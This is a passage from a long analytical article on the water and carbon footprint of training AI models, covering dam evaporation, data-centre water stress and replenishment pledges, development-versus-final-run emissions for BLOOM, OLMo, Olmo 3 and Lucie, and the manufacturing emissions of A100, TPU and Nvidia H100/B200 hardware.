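An analyst can reasonably reduce the 50 litres in two ways. The first is to subtract the water that the valley's soil and plants lost to the air before the dam existed. If that loss was 60 centimetres a year, the dam added only 40, and the figure falls to 20 litres. The second is to divide the evaporation among the reservoir's uses, since many reservoirs also store water for farms and cities, control floods and provide recreation. If electricity provides a quarter of the benefits and the analyst assigns it a quarter of the evaporation, the figure falls again, to 5 litres. Some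 analysts leave the reservoir out altogether, either because agencies built it mainly for irrigation or because the data are too poor, which gives a figure of zero. Analysts can therefore assign the same dam 50, 20, 5 or zero litres, and a reader who sees only the grid average cannot tell which figure they used.

Even a correct average water factor is a poor guide to how much extra water one training run consumes. The lake behind a dam evaporates just as much whether or not the run goes ahead. Dam operators generally have a fixed amount of water to send through their turbines each year, so extra demand mostly raises output elsewhere, in much of the United States at a gas plant. If combined-cycle gas plants with cooling towers supplied the whole 100 GWh, the run would add about 75 million litres, less than a tenth of the UN figure. Average factors are suitable for dividing a grid's total water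 consumption among its customers, but they are a bad basis for advice about where to train. They make Washington State look like the worst place in the country for water, although moving a run there would probably evaporate little extra from its lakes.

### Ceres and the 3.4 trillion gallons

Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, published a far larger estimate in *Water Behind the Watts* in August 2026. It modelled the electricity of data centres in Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona, which together host about half of the American total, and found that these data centres depend on about 3.4 trillion gallons (10.4 million acre-feet) of fresh water a year. That is 16 times the Berkeley estimate for the whole country.

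The two figures measure different things. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the Ceres numbers as withdrawals, and simple division supports this. The total is about 12.9 trillion litres. Even if data centres in the seven states had used all 192 TWh that American data centres consumed in 2024, that would be 67 litres per kWh, far more than any American regional grid evaporates. Much of the press nevertheless reported the total as water that data centres "use". Aquafornia's headline for a Bloomberg Law summary, *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026), is typical, and readers could easily have thought that all 10 million acre-feet were consumed.

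These withdrawals are still surprisingly high. If the seven states used half of the electricity, they withdrew about 134 litres per kWh, three times the national average of 43.8 that Li and colleagues cite. Hydropower may be the reason. Trellis lists it with fossil fuels among the heaviest users of fresh water, and reports that California ranks first among the seven states. Few of California's large power plants draw fresh water from rivers for cooling, but the state has many dams. If Ceres counted water passing through turbines as a withdrawal, the total would rise greatly even though the rivers lost no water.

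Withdrawal figures are useful because even a plant that returns nearly all its cooling water needs enough water to draw on. In droughts and heat waves, operators sometimes have to cut output because the water is too low or too warm. ESG Dive reports that 66 per cent of the electricity generated in the seven states uses water from areas under medium-high to extremely high water stress, and that data centre growth could raise water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32 per cent.

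Comparing power plants with data centres by water withdrawal misleadingly makes the plants look far worse, relative to the data centres, than comparing them by consumption does. According to the Pacific Institute (2026), a typical data centre consumes 74 per cent of the water it withdraws. A power plant that uses river water once consumes around 1 per cent.

### Data centres in dry places

National totals are a poor guide to whether anyone runs short of water. In *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026) describe their study in *Environmental Science & Technology*, which mapped 9,347 data centres worldwide and checked, month by month, whether people in each area consume more water than rivers and rainfall renew. One in four is in a region with at least one month of scarcity a year. About 15 per cent face five months or more, and 6 per cent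 face nine or more. In a warming climate, the share with at least one scarce month could reach a third as early as the 2040s.

The length of the shortage matters most here. Stored water can carry a region through one dry month, but a gap of five months or more usually means drawing down groundwater and rivers. Rosa and Sangiorgio add that data centres run around the clock and cannot stop for a drought. That is true of services with users waiting, but research compute is more flexible, because a laboratory can choose the site of a training run before it starts and can often delay experiments.

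The study counts data centres by location rather than water use, so a small server hall counts the same as a campus that draws millions of gallons a day, and a data centre in a dry region counts even if it evaporates no water. Other measures of scarcity give higher shares. S&P Global's *Beneath the Surface* finds that 43 per cent of 9,055 data centres have high exposure to water stress in the 2020s. In the United States, the Water Foundation reports that two thirds of new construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress. The study's figure of a quarter is therefore at the cautious end of the range, and its main advantage is that it distinguishes seasonal from year-round scarcity.

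None of these maps shows the power plants. *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) summarises work by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici that treats cooling water and power-plant water as two separate problems. This separation makes practical sense because a town can refuse a data centre's application for drinking water but has no say over a coal plant on another river that runs longer to meet the new demand.

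### Promises to put water back

The largest operators have promised to return more water than they consume by 2030. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud division call this being "water positive", and Google aims to replenish 120 per cent of its freshwater consumption. To do so, they pay for projects such as restoring wetlands, mending leaking city pipes and helping farmers irrigate with less water.

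The company then claims an estimated volume, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. As with a carbon offset, nobody can observe that baseline. When an irrigation project pays a farmer to stop flooding a field, withdrawals from the river also fall by more than consumption does, because some of that water was already draining back to the river. A company that sets the reduction in withdrawals against its own evaporation is therefore comparing withdrawal with consumption.

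The pledges generally cover the water companies use in their own operations, for cooling and in offices, but not the water consumed by power plants. If every American data centre operator had met Google's target for its cooling water in 2023, they would have restored about 79 billion litres, or 9 per cent of the roughly 866 billion litres consumed by their data centres and the power plants supplying them. A company can also make such a pledge easier to meet by switching to dry cooling, even where that raises total water consumption.

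Outsiders can seldom check how large the omission is for a particular company. Researchers compared the reports of six large operators in an article republished by InvestMacro and found that the reports did not consistently include water used to generate electricity. Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* reports that Amazon says it tracks this water but has not published the figures, because the industry has no common standard and the results vary widely with the assumptions. Google and Microsoft did not say whether they track it. Amazon's description of the problem is fair, given the spread from 1.29 to 10 litres, but publishing the kilowatt-hours used at each site would let others apply whichever factor they preferred.

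Restoring water in one river basin does not help another unless a canal or pipeline connects them, so restoring a wetland in Wisconsin cannot refill the Colorado River. Even within a basin, a project has to add water upstream of the people who are short of it, in the months when they are short. Under the scarcity weights of Talukder and colleagues, a company that evaporates one litre in a county with a weight of 20 would have to restore 40 litres in a county with a weight of 0.5 to make up for it, and the second county would still get all the benefit.

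An operator can replenish water near a data centre because it knows which water utility supplies the site. Replacing the water used by power plants is harder. Electricity from many plants mixes on the grid, and the plants that respond to a new training run change from hour to hour, so a company would first have to estimate which rivers had lost the water.

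## OLMo and BLOOM: counting the experiments and the hardware

Developers, unlike outsiders, know where a training run took place and how much electricity it used, so the main uncertainty in their accounts is what they chose to count. Two groups have counted much more than the final training run: BigScience, the research workshop that built the language model BLOOM, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that builds the OLMo models.

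### BLOOM's three parts

More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience between May 2021 and May 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and its final training took 118 days on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, put the run at 50.5 tCO2e:

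| Part | tCO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for running the training program | 24.7 | 49% |
| Idle power | 14.6 | 29% |
| Making the servers and GPUs | 11.2 | 22% |

For the first part, Luccioni and colleagues could not log power for the whole run, so they multiplied 1.08 million GPU-hours by 400 watts, the rated power of the Nvidia A100 GPUs in the machine, to get 433 MWh. They used a figure of 57 g of CO2e per kWh for the French grid, which is mostly nuclear.

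The BLOOM study measured idle power on the cluster. With the servers switched off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Switching the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, so computation accounted for only 54 per cent of the 200 kW total. The study attributed the other 91 kW to BLOOM for the length of the run, which added 257 MWh, or 14.6 tonnes of CO2e. The usual method, multiplying GPU energy by a PUE of 1.2, would have added about 5 tonnes, because PUE counts all the power a server draws as useful, even when the server is idle.

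Adding the two electricity figures counts some electricity twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws while idle. Multiplying the measured 200 kW by 118 days gives about 568 MWh, or 32 tonnes, compared with the 39 tonnes in the table. Idle power is the least certain of the three parts. The paper that introduced the model, *BLOOM* (2022), has the same figures for training and manufacture but 45 tonnes for idle power, for a total of 81.

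Even so, the spread is small compared with the errors in outside estimates. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which estimates footprints from details developers have released, puts BLOOM at 220 tonnes because it assumes a different site and electricity mix.

BigScience also recorded the computing it did beyond the final BLOOM run. The whole workshop used 3.46 million GPU-hours, and the electricity for running its programs emitted 66.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 37 per cent of it from the final run. A 104-billion-parameter model accounted for 15.2 tonnes, a 1-billion-parameter model for 9.1 and testing the models for 2.5. BigScience released several of the smaller models, so some of this work was useful in its own right.

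Luccioni and colleagues put the workshop's total emissions at 124 tonnes, including idle power and hardware manufacture. This appears to be a mistake, because they add the entire workshop's 73 tonnes from idle power and manufacture to the final model's 50.5 tonnes, which already include its own share of both. Adding the 73 tonnes to the workshop's 66.3 tonnes from electricity gives about 140 tonnes.

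### How the Allen Institute measured OLMo

Morrison and colleagues describe their 2025 account of OLMo as the first public estimate of the environmental impact of developing a language model. BigScience had already published figures for its intermediate runs, but the OLMo account was the first to include water and to use logged power. The smallest model it covers has 20 million parameters and the largest 13 billion. Each learned from between 1.7 trillion and 5.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

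Each of the institute's servers holds eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and a run used between 2 and 128 servers. The team logged power at sub-second intervals on one server in each run and multiplied the readings by the number of servers. Logging matters because the load is uneven. A GPU rated at 700 watts drew over 600 while training, but little more than 100 whenever the program paused to save a copy of the model.

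The team then applied a PUE of up to 1.2 and a grid intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh to the Texas cluster. The Iowa cluster, which the institute used only for the 13-billion-parameter model, had a PUE of 1.12 and an intensity of about 0.35 kg per kWh. Water consumption comes entirely from the power plants, for the reasons given earlier.

The experiments before the final runs came to 813. Researchers tried different starting values for the parameters, hyperparameters and mixtures of training data, and they trained small models to predict how larger ones would perform. The totals are:

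| Part | Carbon (tCO2e) | Water (thousand litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 159 | 843 |
| Final training runs | 312 | 1,921 |
| Making the hardware | 22 | 4.8 |
| Total | 493 | 2,769 |

Development therefore emitted about half as much as the final runs, or about a third of the total. Later papers have reported this less precisely. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites the OLMo study for the claim that development runs can make up at least half of the total footprint.

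The ratio varies a great deal with the size of the model:

| Model size | Development runs | Development (tCO2e) | Final runs (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 billion | 227 | 36 | 10 |
| 7 billion | 375 | 65 | 176 |
| 13 billion | 156 | 46 | 101 |
| Mixture of experts | 35 | 6 | 18 |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, here 1 billion out of 7 billion. Experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model emitted over three times as much as its final run, presumably because researchers use small models, which need less compute, to test ideas for the large ones. Counting only the experiments done at each model's own size would therefore understate the large models' emissions.

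The line between development and final runs is also a matter of choice. The institute trained six of the "final" models for internal experiments and never released them. They account for about 29 tonnes, and counting them as development raises the ratio from a half to two thirds.

One 7-billion-parameter model is listed with zero carbon emissions and zero water consumption because the institute trained it on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower. Zero is a reasonable approximation for the carbon but a questionable one for the water, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation. At the median that Macknick and colleagues found for American dams, 17 litres per kWh, the run's 149 MWh would have consumed 2.5 million litres, more than all the other final runs together. Finnish reservoirs probably lose less, but the water factor for Iowa probably includes some reservoir losses,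 so the accounting is inconsistent.

The other entry is the 13-billion-parameter run. Its 230 MWh should come to about 90 tonnes at the Iowa figures, but the published number is 101. Applying the PUE twice would produce that number. Correcting it would lower the overall total by only 2 per cent.

### Testing the hardware figure

Morrison and colleagues get the 22 tonnes by attributing 463 kg of CO2e to each GPU and its share of the server. They assume each GPU runs constantly for four years, which works out to 13 g per GPU-hour, or 22 tonnes over 1.65 million GPU-hours.

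The 463 kg comes from the BLOOM study. Luccioni and colleagues had no figures for their own servers, so they took 2,500 kg from the data sheet of a comparable Hewlett Packard Enterprise server without GPUs. They added 150 kg for each of eight A100s, an outside estimate that they describe as a lower bound. This gives 3,700 kg per server, or 463 kg per GPU. Morrison and colleagues applied that figure to H100s, which are newer, larger chips in a different server, because Nvidia had published nothing they could use.

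Nvidia has since put a board of eight H100s at 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per GPU, which is close to the guess of 150, though Nvidia's figure is only partial. The equipment around the servers matters more. *Green500* (2026) assesses a cluster of 80 H100 servers together with its network, storage and spare parts, and finds 387 tonnes, or about 1,200 kg per GPU. Spread over six years of constant use, that is 23 g per GPU-hour. At this rate OLMo's hardware would account for 38 tonnes instead of 22, or 57 with the institute's four-year lifetime.

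The GPU-hour total is probably too low as well. The 1.65 million GPU-hours are consistent with the electricity used in Texas and Iowa, but seem to leave out the work on LUMI and another 7-billion-parameter model. That model's emissions imply a grid nearly twice as carbon-intensive as the Texan one, so the institute must have trained it somewhere else.

The water figure is weaker still. It starts from an estimate that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses 12.33 litres for each square centimetre of chip, which gives 100 litres for the H100's processor. This leaves out the memory chips packaged with the processor, the rest of the server, and the silicon lost at the edges of the wafer, the disc on which factories make chips. Morrison and colleagues elsewhere cite 63 H100s per wafer, which means each processor uses 11 square centimetres of silicon instead of 8, and therefore 138 litres of water.

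They add 2.2 litres per GPU for mining rare earth metals, assuming that these make up 0.1 per cent of the chip's mass, but the arithmetic works only with 10 per cent. None of this changes the conclusion about water, because even a manufacturing figure twenty times higher would be under 4 per cent of the OLMo total.

The largest error in tonnes could come from electricity. The team logged only the GPUs' electricity use, so the 471 tonnes from development and final runs omit processors, memory, fans and network equipment. In a later paper, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) correct for this by multiplying GPU power by 1.74, a factor from the research organisation Epoch AI. If that factor applied to all the OLMo runs, the 471 tonnes would become about 820.

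That may be too much. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) uses metered electricity for the H100 section of Jean Zay, the French supercomputer where BigScience trained BLOOM. The total, including storage and cooling, is about 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour, compared with about 0.7 in the OLMo figure and about 1.3 under the corrected method. Jean Zay runs many kinds of jobs, some lighter than training a language model, so the right figure for OLMo probably lies between the French measurement and the corrected one. That would put the emissions from its electricity at 600 to 820 tonnes.

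### Why manufacture matters more in France

Manufacturing the hardware accounts for 22 per cent of BLOOM's footprint and under 5 per cent of OLMo's. As in the invented run, the difference comes from the grid. Electricity emitted about 36 g per GPU-hour for BLOOM and 240 g for OLMo's two clusters. Manufacturing emissions were slightly lower for BLOOM, at about 10 g per GPU-hour compared with 13 g for OLMo, because the French centre expected to keep its machines for six years at 85 per cent use.

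Hardware's share of the total depends on the grid. If BLOOM had run on the Texas grid, its 690 MWh would have emitted 229 tonnes, and the 11 tonnes from its hardware would have been 5 per cent of the total. If OLMo had used the French grid instead of those in Texas and Iowa, its electricity would have emitted about 65 tonnes, and its hardware would have accounted for a quarter of the total.

The French grid has since become cleaner. Léobet and colleagues used a grid intensity of 21.7 g per kWh to assess the training of Lucie, a 7-billion-parameter model. Jean Zay's H100 section emits 417.5 tonnes a year, of which they attribute 46 per cent to manufacture and 54 per cent to operation. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours at 36.7 g each, for a total of 21 tonnes.

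Their manufacturing total includes much that the BLOOM and OLMo accounts omit. Computers account for 748 tonnes, storage for 541, the cooling system for 612 and power equipment for 268. Together these come to nearly 1,500 kg per GPU, three times the OLMo figure. The 46 per cent also includes 18 tonnes a year from leaking refrigerant and diesel for backup generators, which are not part of manufacturing. Without them the share is 42 per cent.

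Léobet and colleagues spread the carbon from making the computers over ten years, because Jean Zay's operators move old machines to lighter work after about six. If all of it were assigned to the first six years, hardware's share of emissions would rise from 46 to 52 per cent. Keeping machines longer, or buying ones that took less carbon to make, therefore cuts emissions there about as effectively as improving the power supply could. Even with this large hardware share, Lucie still emitted only 37 g per GPU-hour for hardware and electricity together, less than a sixth of what OLMo's electricity alone emitted.

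Léobet and colleagues did not count failed runs or hyperparameter search, and they acknowledge that this understates the footprint by an unknown factor.

### How few studies count these things

Such omissions are normal. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 papers and reports on AI's environmental impact from 2019 to 2025, divides the life of an AI system into eight stages and records which ones each study covers:

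| Stage | Studies (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Making the hardware | 20 |
| Building the infrastructure | 25 |
| Creating and preparing data | 5 |
| Experiments | 8 |
| Final training | 31 |
| Adapting the model after training | 0 |
| Serving users | 36 |
| Disposal | 8 |

These counts include studies that discuss a stage without measuring it. Of the eight that treat experiments as a separate stage, four report the experiments' energy use, two their carbon and one their water. Most of the 25 studies on infrastructure mention buildings only through PUE, which doesn't account for the concrete and steel in them. Fewer than a fifth of the 61 studies report any water use.

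According to the review, ignoring experiments could understate a model's impact by several orders of magnitude. That may be possible in an extreme case, such as an automated search through thousands of model designs, but the language-model accounts suggest a factor closer to 1.5 to 10.

### Olmo 3, where experiments took four fifths of the computing

The review's search ended in autumn 2025. In May 2026, Allen Institute researchers partly filled the gap with an account of the footprint of Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell estimate that building it emitted 4,251 tCO2e and consumed 15.9 million litres of water. The final training runs accounted for only 647 tonnes of those emissions. Development emitted 2,757 tonnes, generating artificial training data 675, and manufacturing the hardware 172.

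Excluding data generation, experiments took 82.2 per cent of the GPU-hours. The authors compare this with about 50 per cent of total compute in the earlier account, but that figure was a ratio to final training. Development took 41 per cent of GPU-hours in the earlier work (680,000 of 1.65 million), so its share has roughly doubled.

The increase comes largely from work that follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then continue with smaller, selected data (mid-training), show the model example answers (supervised fine-tuning), train it to favour the better of two answers (preference optimisation) and finally reward it for answers that a program can check (reinforcement learning). Every stage needs experiments of its own:

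| Stage | GPU-hours (thousands) | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 91.8% |

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of energy because the model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, which works through a problem at length before answering, generated more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. At 32 billion parameters, its separate post-training used 17 times as much energy as the ordinary version's, and 87 per cent of that energy went into generating the attempts. The GPUs that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time while the attempts were being generated.

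The new total is more than eight times the 493 tonnes in the earlier account, but some of the increase comes from a change in method. Without the 1.74 factor that accounts for the rest of the server, the new total would be about five times the earlier one.

The 675 tonnes for generating synthetic data is the least reliable figure. The institute generated this data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but the figure can be reproduced only with the PUE and grid intensity of the Texas cluster. The hardware estimate has the same weakness as before, and it also applies the BLOOM-derived 13 g per GPU-hour to Frontier's AMD chips.

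### Whether the ratio holds at larger laboratories

No large commercial laboratory appears to have published the emissions of its experiments, so the evidence comes from spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used company finances, including those that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public. Final runs accounted for between 10 and 23 per cent of research and development computing spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

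Epoch AI, where Denain and Wu work, began its OpenAI analysis with press reports of the company's total computing costs in 2024. It then made an outside estimate of the cost of the final runs of OpenAI's released models. It counted the rest of the research budget as spending on everything except final runs, so any error in the estimate directly changes the ratio.

Dividing the rest of each model's footprint by that of its final training run makes the cases comparable. The table includes OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta. OPT's developers said experiments roughly doubled its footprint.

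| Case | Other research computing per unit of final training | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2025) | 0.5 | Carbon |
| OPT | about 1 | Carbon |
| BLOOM | 1.7 | Carbon from running programs |
| OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | 3.3 to 9 | Spending |
| Olmo 3 | 4.6 | GPU-hours |

OLMo's ratio of a half is the lowest of the five, and a poor guide for scaling up a published training figure. If a company reports 1,000 tonnes for a final run, its experiments could plausibly bring the total to between 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes. The 2025 account mostly covered pretraining, where final runs are long and the share of experiments is lowest. It was probably right for the institute's work at the time, but developers have since added several stages to training.

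The company figures somewhat overstate the footprint of a single model because they also include experiments for failed products and future models. This complicates estimates per model but does not affect the company's total emissions.

Spending also doesn't track electricity use exactly. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, and Denain and Wu observe that experiments generally use hardware less fully than final runs do. Experiments could therefore account for a smaller share of the electricity than of the spending, though their share of the hardware's embodied carbon would not fall. The difference was small for Olmo 3, the only case in which a developer has measured it, with development taking 82.2 per cent of the GPU-hours and 80.9 per cent of the GPUs' energy.

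## Making the hardware: Nvidia's A100 and Google's TPUs

The hardware figures for BLOOM and OLMo both include a guess that making one GPU emits 150 kg of CO2e. The guess comes from a 2021 blog post about Amazon's cloud servers, where it is described as arbitrary. In 2025 three groups published firmer figures. A European research team took apart broken Nvidia A100s, Google used its own design records to assess five versions of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it develops for AI, and Nvidia released carbon footprints for two of its newer products.

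### Where the carbon comes from

Chip factories, or fabs, build circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. Machines repeatedly coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away part of the coating, in a process that takes hundreds of steps over several months. These machines run day and night, as does the equipment that keeps the air clean and the temperature steady. Google's study *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that TSMC attributes about half of its emissions to the electricity it buys.

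Some of the rest comes from the fluorinated gases that fabs use to etch wafers and clean the machines. One of these, sulphur hexafluoride, warms the climate more than 20,000 times as much as the same mass of CO2. Fabs destroy most of the leftover gas before it leaves the building. A fab that destroys 90 per cent releases ten times as much as one that destroys 99 per cent, so an accurate assessment needs each supplier's destruction rate.

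Yield, the share of working chips on a wafer, matters too, because processing a wafer causes the same emissions however many of its chips work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that processing a wafer emits 1,200 kg and the wafer holds 60 chips. The emissions per working chip are 20 kg if all of them work and about 33 kg if only 36 do. Large chips have lower yields because a speck of dust is more likely to land on each one. Designers partly compensate by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

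AI processors also need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, in stacks of vertically connected memory chips. Each layer of a stack is cut from another wafer, which has its own fab emissions. The stacks and the processor sit on an interposer, a further slice of silicon that wires them together. This package goes onto a circuit board with power modules and a heat sink, and the board goes into a server with ordinary processors and much more memory. In Google's machines, memory of all kinds accounts for about 38 per cent of manufacturing emissions.

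Google estimates that manufacturing one machine with eight TPU v5e chips emits 2,277 kg of CO2e, including 782 kg for the host server that feeds data to the chips. Shipping adds 471 kg, largely because the electronics cross the Pacific by air.

Constructing the data centre also emits a good deal of CO2, because steelmaking burns coal and making cement releases CO2 from limestone. Google estimates these emissions roughly, by spreading its construction footprint, including cooling and power systems, over 20 years and dividing each year's share among its machines according to their electricity use. This comes to about 7 g for every kilowatt-hour a machine uses, which is negligible compared with the emissions of an average grid but a third of what French electricity emits per kilowatt-hour in the Lucie assessment.

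Construction emissions look small because they are spread over the building's 20-year life. A TPU v6e's share is 109 kg over six years, which implies about 360 kg over the full 20 years, compared with 583 kg for making and shipping the chip and its share of the server. Google doesn't publish separate figures for steel, cement and equipment, so it isn't possible to say how much a different building material would save.

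### Taking an A100 apart

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, obtained broken A100s from cloud companies and dismantled the 40-gigabyte version into five parts: casing, heat sink, circuit board, power modules, and the processor with its memory. To find out how much silicon the sealed components held, they dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid and measured the bare chips with a calliper. They then ground the parts to powder, burned off the plastic at 500 °C, dissolved what was left in acid and identified the metals by the light each element gives off when heated in a plasma.

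Falk and colleagues combined these measurements with commercial life cycle databases, which supply typical impacts for a square centimetre of chip or a kilogram of copper. They scored the results in the 16 impact categories of the European Union's Product Environmental Footprint method. They estimated one card's footprint at 141 kg of CO2e, including about 12 per cent for flying it to the data centre and 1.5 per cent for disposal.

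They then charged the card to two training runs. For BLOOM they used the published 1.08 million GPU-hours and the French grid, and for GPT-4 an unofficial figure of 57 million GPU-hours and the grid in Iowa. Both calculations assume that a GPU draws its full rated 400 watts and works without a break for three years. For BLOOM, these are the largest stages in eight of the categories:

| Impact | Largest stage | Share of the total |
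|---|---|---|
| Fossil resources | Use | 98.5% |
| Nutrient pollution on land | Use | 90.1% |
| Climate change | Use | 86.9% |
| Cancer-causing toxicity | Manufacture | 99.6% |
| Minerals and metals | Manufacture | 85.1% |
| Ozone depletion | Manufacture | 83.2% |
| Other human toxicity | Manufacture | 56.6% |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | Manufacture | 37.5% |

Use is the largest source of impact in 11 of the 16 categories for BLOOM and in 10 for GPT-4. For GPT-4, on Iowa's dirtier grid, electricity accounts for 97 per cent of the climate impact, but manufacture still accounts for 94.5 per cent of the cancer toxicity and 71 per cent of the metal depletion. The paper's abstract attributes 96 per cent of BLOOM's climate impact to use, which must be a mistake, because the detailed results give 38.9 tonnes from electricity and 5.8 from the cards, making the share from use 87 per cent.

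The assessment behind that 87 per cent covers only the GPU card, leaving out servers, network, cooling and building. Luccioni and colleagues counted servers and idle machines for the same run and put manufacture at 22 per cent.

Copper accounts for much of the non-carbon damage. The heat sink is 98 per cent copper by weight, and it causes 91 per cent of the cancer toxicity from making the card and 80 per cent of the metal depletion, but only about 4 per cent of the carbon. The processor and its memory account for 82 per cent of the carbon and little of the toxicity. Falk and colleagues argue that the health burden falls on people near chip factories in East and Southeast Asia. Based on their breakdown, though, most of it probably falls near copper mines and smelters, which may be elsewhere.

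Hardware can account for a large share of an impact category even when the total impact is small. Falk and colleagues also divided each result by one person's yearly share of what the planet can bear. Training GPT-4 uses up the annual climate budget of 11,522 people, the cancer-toxicity budget of 708 and the metals budget of 678. On this scale, the climate impact, nearly all of it from electricity, is about 16 times as large as the cancer toxicity from the hardware. The toxicity scores are harder to interpret because they don't account for how many people live near the source.

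The teardown improved the estimate of metal depletion far more than the estimate of carbon. Replacing the database's metal quantities with measured ones raised metal depletion by 33 per cent and carbon by under 2 per cent. The carbon figure depends mostly on what happens in the fab, and dismantling a chip doesn't show how much electricity or gas went into making it. When Falk and colleagues recalculated the processor and memory with a different database, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, the carbon figure changed by around 50 per cent. Because the choice of database matters this much, the closeness of their 141 kg estimate to the old guess of 150 kg is weaker support than it looks.

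### Google's carbon per computation

Unlike the Falk team, Google's engineers know the size of each TPU, its yield, the country where each component comes from and how much process gas their suppliers destroy. Schneider and colleagues combined this information with imec's model of a fab, supplier data on heat sinks and boards, and standard databases. To estimate electricity use, they took readings from the power supplies of Google's TPU machines every five minutes for a month instead of assuming the rated maximum. Rated power was two to six times the measured average, so assessments that rely on it, including Falk's, may overstate the share of the footprint that comes from use.

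Newer chips emit more to make and do far more work, so a total per chip says little about progress. Schneider and colleagues therefore propose a measure called compute carbon intensity:

*compute carbon intensity = lifetime emissions ÷ operations performed over that lifetime*

The unit is grams of CO2e per exaFLOP, a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations. A TPU v6e accounts for 692 kg of embodied carbon and 2,141 kg from electricity, counting Google's clean-power purchases. It performs about 18,200 exaFLOPs in six years, or 156 g per exaFLOP. On this basis, Schneider and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, at 314,000 exaFLOPs, would emit 107 tonnes on TPU v4 chips and 89 tonnes on the later v5p.

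The table gives lifetime emissions per chip in kilograms, including a share of the emissions from the server and the building. The location-based columns use 366 g of emissions per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids where Google operated in 2023. The market-based columns use 135 g, which credits Google's clean-energy purchases.

| Chip | Embodied | Electricity, location-based | Electricity, market-based | Embodied share, location-based | Embodied share, market-based |
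|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 386 | 3,137 | 1,166 | 11% | 25% |
| v4 (2020) | 693 | 6,187 | 2,301 | 10% | 23% |
| v5e (2023) | 402 | 3,104 | 1,154 | 11% | 26% |
| v5p (2023) | 1,101 | 11,532 | 4,288 | 9% | 20% |
| v6e (2024) | 692 | 5,759 | 2,141 | 11% | 24% |

Embodied carbon is about a tenth of the total by one method and a quarter by the other, for identical machines. The shares differ because Google's contracts reduce the emissions counted for its own electricity, while the fabs' electricity is counted at the average of their local grids. Under a stricter method that credits clean power only in the hour and region of its use, Google's factor is 212 g and the embodied share of a v6e is about 17 per cent. In the regions where Google already exceeds 90 per cent clean power by that method, the factor is 31 g, and manufacture and construction account for close to 60 per cent. If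 the factories also reached 90 per cent clean power, manufacturing emissions would fall by 47 per cent, but Schneider and colleagues consider that a remote prospect because electricity is much dirtier in the Asian countries that make most of the parts.

*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) updated the figures for Google's newer Ironwood chip, which emits 3.7 times less per operation than the v5p. Embodied carbon accounts for 8 per cent of Ironwood's emissions under location-based accounting and 23 per cent under market-based accounting. The ratio of manufacturing to operational emissions has barely changed in six years, although both fell sharply per operation.

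A weakness of the measure is that it counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although 8-bit operations use less energy. A fleet that moves to 8-bit arithmetic therefore improves its score even if it trains the same model with the same number of operations. The model's emissions do fall, but some of the gain comes from software rather than the chip.

Google tested this by running the same two training jobs on v5e and v6e machines. Emissions per training step fell by 39 per cent for one job and 27 per cent for the other, while the fleet-wide measure fell by about 60 per cent. Two jobs are a small sample, but a laboratory may see a smaller gain on its own work than the fleet-wide gain.

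### Nvidia's own footprints

Nvidia's assessments cover a baseboard, the large circuit board that carries eight GPUs. *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives a footprint of 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent for a board with H100s, and a matching summary gives 2,274 kg for the newer B200 board. The engineering firm WSP did the calculations with supplier data for over 90 per cent of each product's weight, and a third party reviewed them.

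Memory is the main reason for the increase. Its emissions rose from 546 kg on the H100 board to 1,123 kg on the B200 board, and that 577 kg rise is 60 per cent of the difference between the two boards. Memory capacity more than doubled, while emissions per gigabyte fell by less than a tenth. Peak computing speed also more than doubled, so the B200 board does more computing per kilogram of manufacturing emissions, although its total emissions are higher.

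The published figures per chip look very different, mostly because they cover different things:

| Chip | CO2e per chip (kg) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| A100, Falk and colleagues | 141 | Card, delivery and disposal |
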